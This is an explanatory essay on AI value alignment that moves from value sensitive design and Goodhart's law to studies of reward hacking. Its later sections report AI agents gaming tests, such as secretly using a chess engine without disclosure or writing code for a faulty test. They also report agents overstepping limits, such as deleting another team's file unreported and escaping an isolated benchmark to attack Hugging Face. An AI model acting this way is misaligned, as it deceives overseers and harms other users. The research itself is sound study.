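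LaCroix argues that nobody can align a system with "the values of humanity" because there is almost nothing specific that everyone wants. Nearly everyone agrees on abstractions such as justice and welfare, but these are too vague to determine where software should send a patrol car. He concludes that alignment is always relative to some principal and always a matter of degree, so we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what we give up to align it. Alignment is also easier for narrow systems. He suggests that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, succeeded partly because its task was well defined and few people had a direct stake in it.

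This argument is persuasive against anyone who hopes to find a detailed list of shared values and program it into a technology. It is less persuasive as a case that no values apply to everyone, because people can disagree about something when some of them are wrong.

Dropping "human values" makes the problem easier to investigate. Researchers can check whether arrests are a good measure of crime without first agreeing on a theory of the good, and they can do so for existing systems. In *Travis LaCroix, Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's textbook, Nyrup (2026) fully accepts the objectives axis for this sort of reason but has doubts about the rest.

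One doubt about the comparison is that an AI system may have no information about its own conduct, whereas the agent in the economic problem usually knows more about its conduct than the principal does. The comparison therefore risks treating the system too much like a person. Nyrup also doubts that delegation can account for everyone whom a technology harms. He imagines a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips and who never used anything made from them. Part of the injustice is that she was excluded from any delegation, so it seems odd to call it a problem of delegation. Nyrup would reserve the name "value alignment problem" for faults in the objective and treat these as one part of a broader class of problems.

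There are two further reasons to agree with him. First, if Maria's robot behaves perfectly but she has no way of checking, her problem is one of control, because the robot hasn't failed to serve any value. Second, LaCroix's account makes alignment relative to principals, so the wiretapping network is aligned for the secret police and misaligned for the people they persecute. That is true, but we also want to say that the misalignment matters more, and for that we need a view about what is worth serving. LaCroix leaves such conflicts to institutions, which would need such a view too.

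### The theory of value behind technical work

LaCroix borrows openly from economics. In their August 2026 review, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues argue that most technical alignment research also borrows from it, but without acknowledgment. The economic theory they mean holds that people have stable preferences, that their choices reveal these preferences, and that a rational person maximizes utility, a number that represents how far an outcome satisfies those preferences.

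Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict these choices and scores each answer, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

Smart and colleagues began with four influential alignment papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. After discarding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, they had 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined "value" and whether it identified whose values it meant. They found that:

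- 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values;
- 90% treated values as measurable;
- 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles;
- 87% used utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly;
- 91% did not specify which people's values they meant.

Some of the results are less reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report about 85% overall agreement between annotators, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. Annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treated them as fixed means very little. They agreed roughly 85% of the time on preferences and on utility maximization.

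The choice of starting papers is a bigger limitation. Three of the four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods. Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximization is unsurprising because those methods have utility maximization built in. The review is therefore good evidence about one large and influential branch of alignment research up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the whole field. The practice has spread beyond research papers, though. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes most widely deployed AI systems as resting on the assumption that matching people's preferences will also match their values.

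Smart and colleagues think that using preferences commits researchers to the economists' theory of value, but doctors use thermometers without believing that health is a temperature. The best reply on the researchers' behalf is that training works by raising or lowering a score, so a system needs a measurable target, and "justice" cannot be one unless someone turns it into a measurement. Preferences are relatively cheap to collect, and researchers can use them while admitting their limits. One paper in the review says that its method aligned a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

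The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects this reply. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her argument that non-evaluative stand-ins cannot approximate values across a wide range of circumstances, even if their short-term results are impressive. She wants AI that processes evaluative facts directly, and thinks it would have to be "small AI". It is unclear how a machine could do this unless someone first represented those facts in a form it can use, which would bring back the problem of stand-ins.

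Researchers do seem to need a measurable target, but that need doesn't explain why the target should be a choice between two answers, or why so many papers don't report whose choices they used. The method may also limit which values a system can serve. Gabriel pointed out that because reinforcement learning maximizes a reward, it will probably be easier to align it with utilitarianism, which also maximizes something, than with a theory on which people have rights that no total benefit can override. Researchers who call preferences a temporary stand-in should be able to describe what would show that the stand-in had failed.

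### Whether a toaster can be aligned

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and finds that definitions of value alignment vary, are often shallow and are sometimes missing. Part of the confusion arises because researchers use "alignment" to mean quite different things.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) calls an AI system aligned if its goals match human goals, and safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests. He argues that alignment in this sense is not always desirable, because an AI system with the moral standing of a person should have enough self-respect to reject human goals when they conflict with its own interests.

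Engineers also use "alignment" to mean a kind of training, and they call a model that has been through it an "aligned model". Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, distinguish four uses of the term in work on language models alone: this training, which introduces values from outside; a fairly technical use in modelling sequences; the ethical evaluation of what a model produces; and the use in debates about existential risk.

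Others, such as McKinlay and colleagues, define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, the sociologist contrasts "thin" alignment, which means encoding values in a system, with "thick" alignment, which pays attention to the social setting in which people use it.

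In the broadest sense, a technology is aligned if it serves the values it ought to serve. Nyholm's categories fit this sense, and so does *Twisted thinking*, which argues that because technology should be aligned with our values, we should examine those values critically.

A product can be aligned in some of these senses but not others. Suppose a tobacco company trains a chatbot to persuade teenagers to smoke. The chatbot has had alignment training, and its goals match the company's, but it doesn't serve any value it ought to serve.

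A toaster has no goals that could match anyone's, and nobody trains it. Most of Gabriel's targets don't suit it either. It follows instructions in that it has a dial, but it can't work out that someone who turned the dial to maximum didn't intend to burn the toast. It can still serve people's interests, for instance by switching itself off before it starts a fire. Similarly, a bridge too low for buses can be unfair without having aims. In the broad sense, then, toasters and bridges can be aligned or misaligned, as agents can.

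The broad sense of "aligned" is the one we ultimately care about in agents, because matching goals is neither necessary nor sufficient for serving values. A robot with exactly the right goals can misread a label and bring Maria the wrong pills. A trading program whose only goal is profit can treat customers fairly for years because fairness happens to be profitable. One might object that "aligned" in this sense means little more than "good", and that Nyholm stretches the word as much as LaCroix does. There is some truth in this, since we can criticize a toaster for burning toast without calling it misaligned.

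Goals matter because they affect how a system will behave when circumstances change. The trading program may start cheating its customers once that becomes more profitable. A toaster's timer only approximates how brown the toast is, so it will burn thinner bread, but the toaster won't find new ways to make the timer run out. An agent may satisfy its objective in ways nobody thought to rule out, which also makes it harder to test. Anyone can test a toaster with a few slices of bread, but there may be no reliable measure of an AI technology's alignment with a given value, a question debated at a round table co-hosted by the Delft Design for Values Institute (2023).

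## How designers turn a value into requirements

Engineers with deadlines can't wait for a reliable measure of alignment. They need instructions that someone can check, and "respect privacy" is not one of them. Design for values is a family of methods for considering moral values from the start of the design process and turning them into design requirements, which are concrete, checkable properties that a product must have. The best-known method is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed for computer systems and others have since applied to energy technologies, drones and care robots.

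### Stakeholders and investigations

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, ask designers to work out early on whom a product will affect. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are all the other people its use affects. Designers of computerized medical records, for example, often considered the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who would use them, but gave too little thought to the patients. A patient may never use the system, but it holds the details of her illness. The textbook *Designing for Values* points out that the distinction concerns how an effect reaches people, and that indirect stakeholders may be affected as much as direct ones, or more.

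Designers then carry out three kinds of investigation, moving back and forth between them:

- conceptual investigations, which work out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and what those values mean;
- empirical investigations, which use interviews, surveys, experiments and the like to find out how people understand and rank the values, and whether they act as they say they do;
- technical investigations, which examine how the features of existing products help or hinder the values, or design new features to support them.

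One of the first projects to use the method concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' computers, often to recognize the visitors later. In 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors nor asked for their consent. In a poll that year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent. Friedman, Edward Felten and their colleagues set out to build a web browser that supported informed consent.

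They began with a conceptual investigation of what informed consent is, drawing on sources such as the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for research on human subjects. They settled on five criteria. Users must receive accurate information about the likely benefits and harms (disclosure) and understand it (comprehension). They must not be coerced (voluntariness) and must be capable of consenting (competence). They also need a clear opportunity to refuse, or to withdraw later (agreement).

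The team then carried out a technical investigation, using these criteria to judge versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more ways to refuse them. But in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. The information browsers gave about cookies left out the possible harms and benefits. Internet Explorer users who didn't want third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

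The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. Whenever a site set a cookie, an entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. The user could click the entry to learn more about the cookie or manage it.

Empirical tests during development led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who have to answer too many trivial requests may stop paying attention before an important one arrives, or start accepting or refusing everything automatically. The team might not have found this criterion by analyzing medical consent further, since patients sign only a few forms while web users encounter cookies all day. Studying users changed the team's original definition, which is a good reason to go back and forth between the investigations.

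### The values hierarchy

The cookie team could turn its value into a design fairly easily because the criteria for informed consent already resembled instructions. Most values are vaguer. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), van de Poel proposed a tool for them called the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In design, most norms are goals that the product should achieve.

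Engineers already do something similar for safety. *Designing for Values* gives the example of a norm, derived from the value of safety, that a bridge should hold five times its expected load. The norm doesn't specify how thick the beams should be, because engineers can meet it with several designs.

Designers specify a value as norms and then specify the norms as requirements. To trace a requirement back up to a value, they ask what each item is for the sake of. In lecture slides on biofuels, van de Poel includes the requirement that the fuel come from something inedible. This is for the sake of not raising food prices, which is for the sake of justice among people alive today, which is for the sake of sustainability. If one thing is for the sake of another, the second can't also be for the sake of the first, so the chain has to end in something people pursue for its own sake. One might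 object that the top two values here are in the wrong order, because some people want sustainability for the sake of justice, so whoever draws the hierarchy has to choose which of them goes on top.

Designers can't deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. A valid deduction adds nothing to its premises, but a requirement typically contains a number or a material that the norm above it didn't mention. Designers have to draw this extra content from judgement and knowledge of the particular case, and two sensible people can add different content without either making a logical mistake. So a good value doesn't automatically justify the requirements beneath it, because their justification also depends on the steps that led to them.

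Before specifying a value, designers also need to know what they mean by it. Van de Poel calls this conceptualization, and it depends much less on the particular product than specification does. His example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control over one's information, the app can collect more, but it must let users decide who sees what and change their minds. On a third conception, information should go only where the norms of the situation allow, so medical data may go to a doctor but not to an employer. The designers then have to establish those norms and build them into the app. All three apps would protect privacy in some sense, but a user who wanted one of them could feel cheated by another.

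### Room for a hen

Van de Poel's main example is housing for laying hens. Battery cages came into use as an efficient way to produce eggs, and the original requirements concerned things like how many eggs each hen laid and how much feed that took. Moral values, including the hens' welfare, became important later.

To regulate hen welfare, governments needed a clearer idea of what welfare meant for a hen. They got it from ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural surroundings. Ethologists identified needs that hens have in those surroundings, and these needs led to norms: a hen should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, freedom to scratch and take dustbaths, and a perch to rest on.

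The norms then became numerical requirements. From 1988, new cages in the European Community had to give each hen at least 450 square centimetres of floor, a little under three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. The cages also had to be at least 40 centimetres high over at least 65% of that area. Later European rules also required nests and perches, in what the industry calls enriched cages, and banned the older, barren cages from 2012.

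People can reasonably dispute each of these steps, as well as the choice of what to design, which comes before the hierarchy. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture by van de Poel at which someone asked whether a designer who cares about hens should be designing a cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that what to design is an important moral question, but said his approach doesn't cover it.

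The next dispute is over what welfare is. Van de Poel notes that one could doubt whether natural circumstances exist, or ask why they should set the standard. One could instead define welfare by how hens feel, and perhaps measure their stress. The two definitions could conflict if, for example, hens bred for generations in captivity no longer missed something their ancestors needed. The Delft institute's write-up criticizes the diagram of the hierarchy for having no level for choices like this, and proposes adding a fourth between values and norms. That seems right, because with only three levels the norms can appear to follow from welfare itself rather than from one theory of it.

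At the level of norms, a critic can ask whether the list is complete and whether everything on it matters to the hen. According to CIWF, a group that campaigns against factory farming, experiments have shown that hens will go to great effort to reach nest boxes, perches, extra space, and litter in which to peck and dustbathe. The experiments show that hens want these things, which is good but incomplete evidence that they need them.

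The figures are the easiest part to criticise. *Laying hen standards comparison*, from the animal welfare charity RSPCA, gives the current legal minimum for British cages as 750 square centimetres per hen, 600 of them usable. The RSPCA's own standard is 1,111 usable square centimetres, nearly twice the legal usable minimum. Each figure is someone's specification of "enough space", and no rule of logic makes one better than another. The lower figures probably reflect the price of eggs as well as the needs of hens. If so, they include a trade-off between two values, even though they look like a specification of one.

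A figure per hen also leaves out how many hens share the space. At 1,111 square centimetres per hen, a thousand hens in a barn can walk around in 111 square metres, while a hen kept alone would be in a box 33 centimetres square.

### Tests of an adequate specification

Since designers can't prove a specification correct, van de Poel offers tests for whether it is adequate. When they turn a value into norms, each norm should be a fitting response to the value, and the norms together should be a sufficient response. When they turn norms into requirements, the requirements should be more specific about where the norm applies, what its goal is or how to achieve it. Finally, designers should ask whether meeting the requirements would count as respecting the value.

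A rule that cages be painted yellow would fail the test of fittingness unless hens liked yellow. Requiring enough floor space is fitting, but a cage could meet the 1988 figures for floor space and height without containing a nest or a perch. By the ethologists' account of what hens need, meeting those figures was not enough to respect their welfare.

The tests can expose a bad specification. They are less useful for choosing between decent ones, such as 750 and 1,111 square centimetres, because they depend on what "counts as" respecting welfare, which is what the farmer and the charity disagree about. Van de Poel accepts that people can often defend several specifications. He thinks designers should at least make their choices public, especially when the product affects people other than the designers.

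He also suggests using the hierarchy to locate disagreements. If the farmer and the charity both think welfare means being able to behave naturally, they can settle much of their disagreement by watching how hens use extra space. If the farmer thinks welfare means good health, those observations won't change his mind, and the two need to argue about the definition first.

### Objections to the method

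Friedman and colleagues list thirteen values that often matter in computer systems, including privacy, trust, autonomy, freedom from bias and calmness. Some critics would rather ask stakeholders what they value than start from a list. Friedman and colleagues reply that their list is only a prompt and is far from complete. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (2021), Umbrello and van de Poel find faults in both approaches. A list can omit a value that matters in the case at hand. Stakeholders, too, may not put an important value into words, and designers may not invite the people who would have mentioned it.

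*Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design?* argues more broadly that value-sensitive methods rest on a narrow idea of persons and social life, biased towards Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Friedman and colleagues anticipated a similar objection, and hold that some values are universal when described abstractly but vary when described concretely. For instance, Inuit families living in an igloo protect privacy through conventions rather than separate rooms. This reply is plausible, but it concedes much of the criticism, because designers have to work at the concrete level, where Friedman and colleagues expect cultures to differ.

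Van de Poel considers five sources from which designers could get values: themselves, stakeholders, a moral theory, an authority such as the European Union's expert group on AI, or an AI system that elicits values from people. He thinks none is good enough alone and recommends combining them. To separate values from preferences, he asks whether they give us reason to favour something. A car's safety does, but its red paint probably doesn't. However, people who disagree about values will often disagree about reasons too.

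Designers usually choose the stakeholders, which raises a similar problem. Friedman and colleagues admit that almost everyone on Earth might count as an indirect stakeholder in some products. Their rule of thumb is to prioritize people the product affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat.

In one project, researchers put large screens in offices to show a live view of a nearby plaza, hoping to give workers some of the benefits of a real window. The team realized that people crossing the plaza were stakeholders too, because they were on camera without knowing it. It surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30, and found that more women than men were worried about their privacy. But the method did not guarantee that the researchers would consider the passers-by, and a company selling the screens would have had less reason to do so.

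The most serious objection is that there is little evidence that the method leads to better products. Van de Poel, who has done as much as anyone to develop it, finds few good examples of projects that dealt with several values from beginning to end and whose results were then evaluated systematically. He adds that there are no good methods yet for checking whether a design embodies the values its designers intended. Friedman and colleagues call the cookie project a proof of concept, and it does show that programmers could build such a browser, but it doesn't show whether users made wiser decisions about cookies.

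Researchers tested the office screens in a controlled experiment, using heart-rate monitors and a covered window for comparison. In the preliminary results, people looked at the screen as often as at a real window, but when they looked for thirty seconds or more, the real window helped them recover more from mild stress. This is evidence that the method can show when a design falls short of the value it is meant to serve, provided that someone tests the design experimentally.

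Reports from people who have used the method are mixed. In *A robot with human values*, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues describe using it on a robotic system for agriculture and food. It broadened the technical researchers' view of what the robot had to do beyond functioning, but five features of the method held them back, one being that it is unclear about what to do when values conflict. Van de Poel offers strategies for such conflicts, though he doesn't think any one of them is best in every situation.

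The projects above are fairly good evidence that the method makes designers notice and state choices they would otherwise make by default. The stronger claim, that the resulting products serve people's values better, is mostly untested, though nothing above shows that the method fails.

### Adapting the method to machine learning

Unlike a cage, a system that learns may not stay as its designers specified it. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax office that builds a neural network to pick out tax returns for extra scrutiny. One of its design values is freedom from bias. An obvious requirement is that the network not use ethnicity as an input. The designers may also have to exclude postcodes, since these can reveal ethnicity. They also need to check that the training examples are representative and that the network isn't copying the prejudices of the civil servants it learns from.

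Even then, the network may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such a bias emergent, because it arises from learning, and opaque, because people may not find it by inspecting the network. The designers could meet every requirement on their list and still build an unfair system.

Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes to the method. They would add a ready-made set of norms for AI, such as introducing systems gradually and testing them at each stage. They would distinguish the values a system promotes from those it only respects, so that designers aim to do some social good as well as avoid harm. They would also continue monitoring and redesign for as long as the system is in use. This third change does the most to address emergent bias, because monitoring can reveal biases that designers didn't foresee and so couldn't write requirements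 against.

The tax office could also train the network to be fair as well as accurate, which Umbrello and van de Poel think would make bias much less likely. This requires a numerical measure of fairness, and van de Poel warns elsewhere that the usual measures leave out important aspects, such as whether the procedure was fair.

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues adapt the hierarchy of values, norms and requirements to Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition with dangerous flare-ups. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a twelve-item questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. Its advice ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately. In their sketch, the value is well-being, one norm is to make flare-ups less likely, and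 the requirement is an app that calculates the risk and recommends ways to reduce it.

Ziegfeld and colleagues think a hierarchy like this is too static, because it doesn't show how the app's advice affects several values together over time. An app that sends patients to the doctor at the first cough is safe for them but burdens the health service, while one that waits too long puts their health at risk. They want to replace fixed requirements with a range of acceptable behaviour within which the app can act by itself, and use feedback to keep it there.

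Ziegfeld and colleagues are developing workshops for stakeholders to find out where the limits should be. They first held a focus group with a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, and turned the dilemmas they heard about into three short fictional scenarios. They then tried out the scenarios in a pilot workshop on identifying values with three participants from their own institute, who received a list of common healthcare values to help them express their thoughts. The researchers present the workshop results as illustrations of their method, and the results can't be more than that because the participants were colleagues rather than patients.

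Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, started from the people concerned. Eight Korean Christians kept diaries about their prayers for two weeks, and the researchers drew four values from the diaries and interviews: authenticity, self-improvement, serenity and community. They then sketched four AI systems that might assist prayer and showed the sketches to 21 Korean Christians. These participants cared most about authenticity, a genuine connection to the divine. They often felt that AI's mere presence made prayer less authentic, particularly when the system took too much of the lead.

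Kwon and colleagues conclude that leaving AI out can be a legitimate design choice. This is close to the question about the cage that van de Poel said was outside his approach. It could come up in the prayer study because the researchers used sketches to provoke discussion and had not committed to building any of them.

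## Why specified objectives miss what people value

In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and a god grants the wish exactly as he worded it, so his food and wine turn to gold too. Midas also wanted to eat, but he didn't think to mention it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) to explain what can go wrong when people give a machine an objective. Gabriel and Ghazavi quote Russell's warning that we may inadvertently give machines "objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own".

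Designers who work their way down from a value to norms and requirements take more care than Midas did, but the same argument applies to them:

1. Designers can state only part of what they care about.
2. A strong optimizer, meaning a system that is good at finding whatever scores highest on an objective, pushes the stated part as far as it will go.
3. This uses up things that the unstated part depends on.
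4. So the better the system is at its job, the more of the unstated part it sacrifices.

Russell also points out that if an objective leaves out a variable the system can affect, the highest-scoring solution often sets that variable to an extreme value, because doing so doesn't lower the score. The result can be terrible if someone cares about that variable, even though the machine has no hostile aims and follows its instructions correctly.

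### Goodhart's law in a clinic

A hypothetical clinic has ten hours of nurse time a day. Each 15-minute appointment does no good unless the patient later gets a five-minute call about the test results. The manager tells a scheduling program to maximize the number of patients the nurses see, but forgets about the calls.

If the program gives *h* hours to appointments, the nurses see 4*h* patients and have time for 12(10 − *h*) calls. The number of patients they fully treat is the smaller of those two figures.

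| Hours on appointments | Patients seen (the proxy) | Patients fully treated (the value) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 7.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 36 | 12 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 |

Up to 7.5 hours of appointments, the number of patients seen equals the number treated. A manager who checked the records of ordinary days would find a perfect correlation and conclude that patients seen was an excellent measure. Beyond 7.5 hours, each extra hour adds four patients seen but reduces the number treated by twelve, and the schedule the program ranks highest has forty patients seen and none treated.

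This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the clinic, the number of patients seen was a reliable proxy only while nobody tried very hard to increase it.

Giving the program credit for calls as well will change its schedule only if each completed call counts for more than a third as much as an appointment. If a call counts for a quarter as much, the sensible schedule scores 30 + 7.5 = 37.5, but ten hours of appointments still scores 40, so the program still makes no calls. If a call counts for half as much, the sensible schedule scores 45, and the program chooses it. The manager therefore has to give enough weight to what she left out, and she may have no idea how much is enough.

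### How good are the premises?

The first premise is plausible for goals as vague as health or fairness, but some tasks look simple enough to state completely. Chess is one, since the rules define winning. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's model Astra that the test measured its ability to play chess against a top algorithm. In all 20 runs, the model used a chess engine available on the computer and never disclosed this in its final output. It won 19 games and drew one.

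Hoang then wondered whether "your ability" could reasonably include the tools at hand, because OpenAI trains the model to use tools. So Hoang added a short definition saying that a test of the model's own ability measures what it can work out for itself. In five more runs, the model read the definition, didn't use the engine, and lost. Some apparent cheating may therefore result from unclear instructions that a paragraph can fix. But five runs is very few, and the model's silence about the engine is harder to excuse as a misreading. Hoang also knew what to clarify only after seeing the model use the engine.

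Closing gaps in an objective one at a time can greatly reduce cheating, but it doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. Under the baseline prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, for example by finding a published solution online. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test. The incompleteness argument implies such a shift, because blocking one shortcut makes the next one relatively more attractive.

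The second premise is true only of systems that optimize hard. If the manager had told the program to stop at 30 patients, the clinic would have been fine. Training a system on a score pushes it towards high scores, but the finished system won't necessarily pursue them regardless of the consequences.

The third premise is the weakest. An unstated value suffers when it competes with the stated one for something scarce, as calls compete with appointments for the nurses' time. Below 7.5 hours they did not compete, and treating more patients may also have served another unstated value by shortening the waiting list. So an incomplete objective is dangerous when both the optimizer is strong and what the objective leaves out competes with what it includes. This conclusion is more modest than the lesson of the Midas story, but it still covers a great many cases because time, money and attention are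 scarce almost everywhere.

### Agents that follow the letter of a task

The argument predicts behaviour that AI researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this as meeting a task's checks while going against its intent.

The broadest recent comparison is a reward-hacking test of 20 models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

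Cheating rates varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Newer models from the same company tended to cheat less. The earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in between 8.0% and 19.5%. This is evidence against a simple reading of the incompleteness argument, on which more capable systems should cheat more. Developers have presumably been training against cheating, with some success.

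The exact ranking of the best models means little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. More generally, the cleverest cheating goes unnoticed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute treats its estimates of cheating as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looks for cheating may miss some.

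Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to examine what makes them cheat. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that deliberately produced the wrong answer.

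Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, found only in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

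The incompleteness argument doesn't quite explain this result, because the instructions did state the rule against cheating. Like the clinic's calls when they counted for a quarter of an appointment, the rule was included but often had too little weight to change what the agents did once they knew what counted as success.

Cheating also spread. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission and may also supply a method that works. Both explanations are probably right. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted", which suggests permission, but permission can't explain why agents cheated after seeing rejected cheats.

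In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating did not always spread.

These experiments show how badly some agents behave when tempted, not how often agents cheat at work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models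 cheat more may depend on the setting.

Some evidence comes from outside planned tests. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

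Everyday complaints about AI agents are mostly milder. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 6% of them as reward hacking and 43% as overeagerness, and rated about four-fifths of all incidents as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks passed without incident, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

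### Learning values from human judgments

People can often recognize what they want without being able to define it, so it is attractive to have a system learn values instead of giving it a written objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback learns them from people's choices between pairs of answers. Russell favours a version in which the machine treats the true objective as unknown and uses what people do as evidence about it. If a scheduling program built this way were uncertain whether the calls matter, it would have a reason to check with the manager before cutting them to zero. This uncertainty weakens the second premise, because a system that is uncertain about its measure has less reason to optimize it to an extreme.

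But the system still learns a proxy. Suppose the clinic asks patients to rate their care as they leave. They haven't had their calls yet, and some don't know to expect one. A program that learned from these ratings would give weight to appointments and none to calls, as before. Chatbots have a similar problem. Vaid notes that developers train them to produce work that human evaluators prefer, and that as a result the chatbots tend to agree with their users' views.

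The clinic could ask its patients a month later, when they would know whether the treatment had worked. That would give better data, but more slowly, and it still wouldn't capture anything patients can't judge. Learned values are limited by what judges notice, but this is usually a less severe limit than the one on written objectives, which depend on what designers think to write down. That is a good reason to use human judgments, but not to optimize very hard for them.

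### Writing down principles and reasons

AI companies also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models on them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) contrasts giving a model clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgment. Anthropic grants that rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but it mostly chose judgment because rules can work out badly in situations that their writers didn't anticipate. That concern is the first premise of the incompleteness argument. Anthropic therefore explains the purpose of its guidance, so that the model can work out what to do in situations the guidance doesn't cover.

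Most of the constitution therefore gives Claude considerations to weigh and explains the reasoning behind them, which Anthropic wants Claude to understand and, ideally, agree with. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals to use their judgment instead of a checklist. The constitution also has a few absolute rules, called hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. It generally ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's other values. According to The Decoder, the previous constitution was basically a list of principles, and Anthropic uses the new one to generate training data.

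OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a similar reason for the change: models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec's five underlying values are now faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict.

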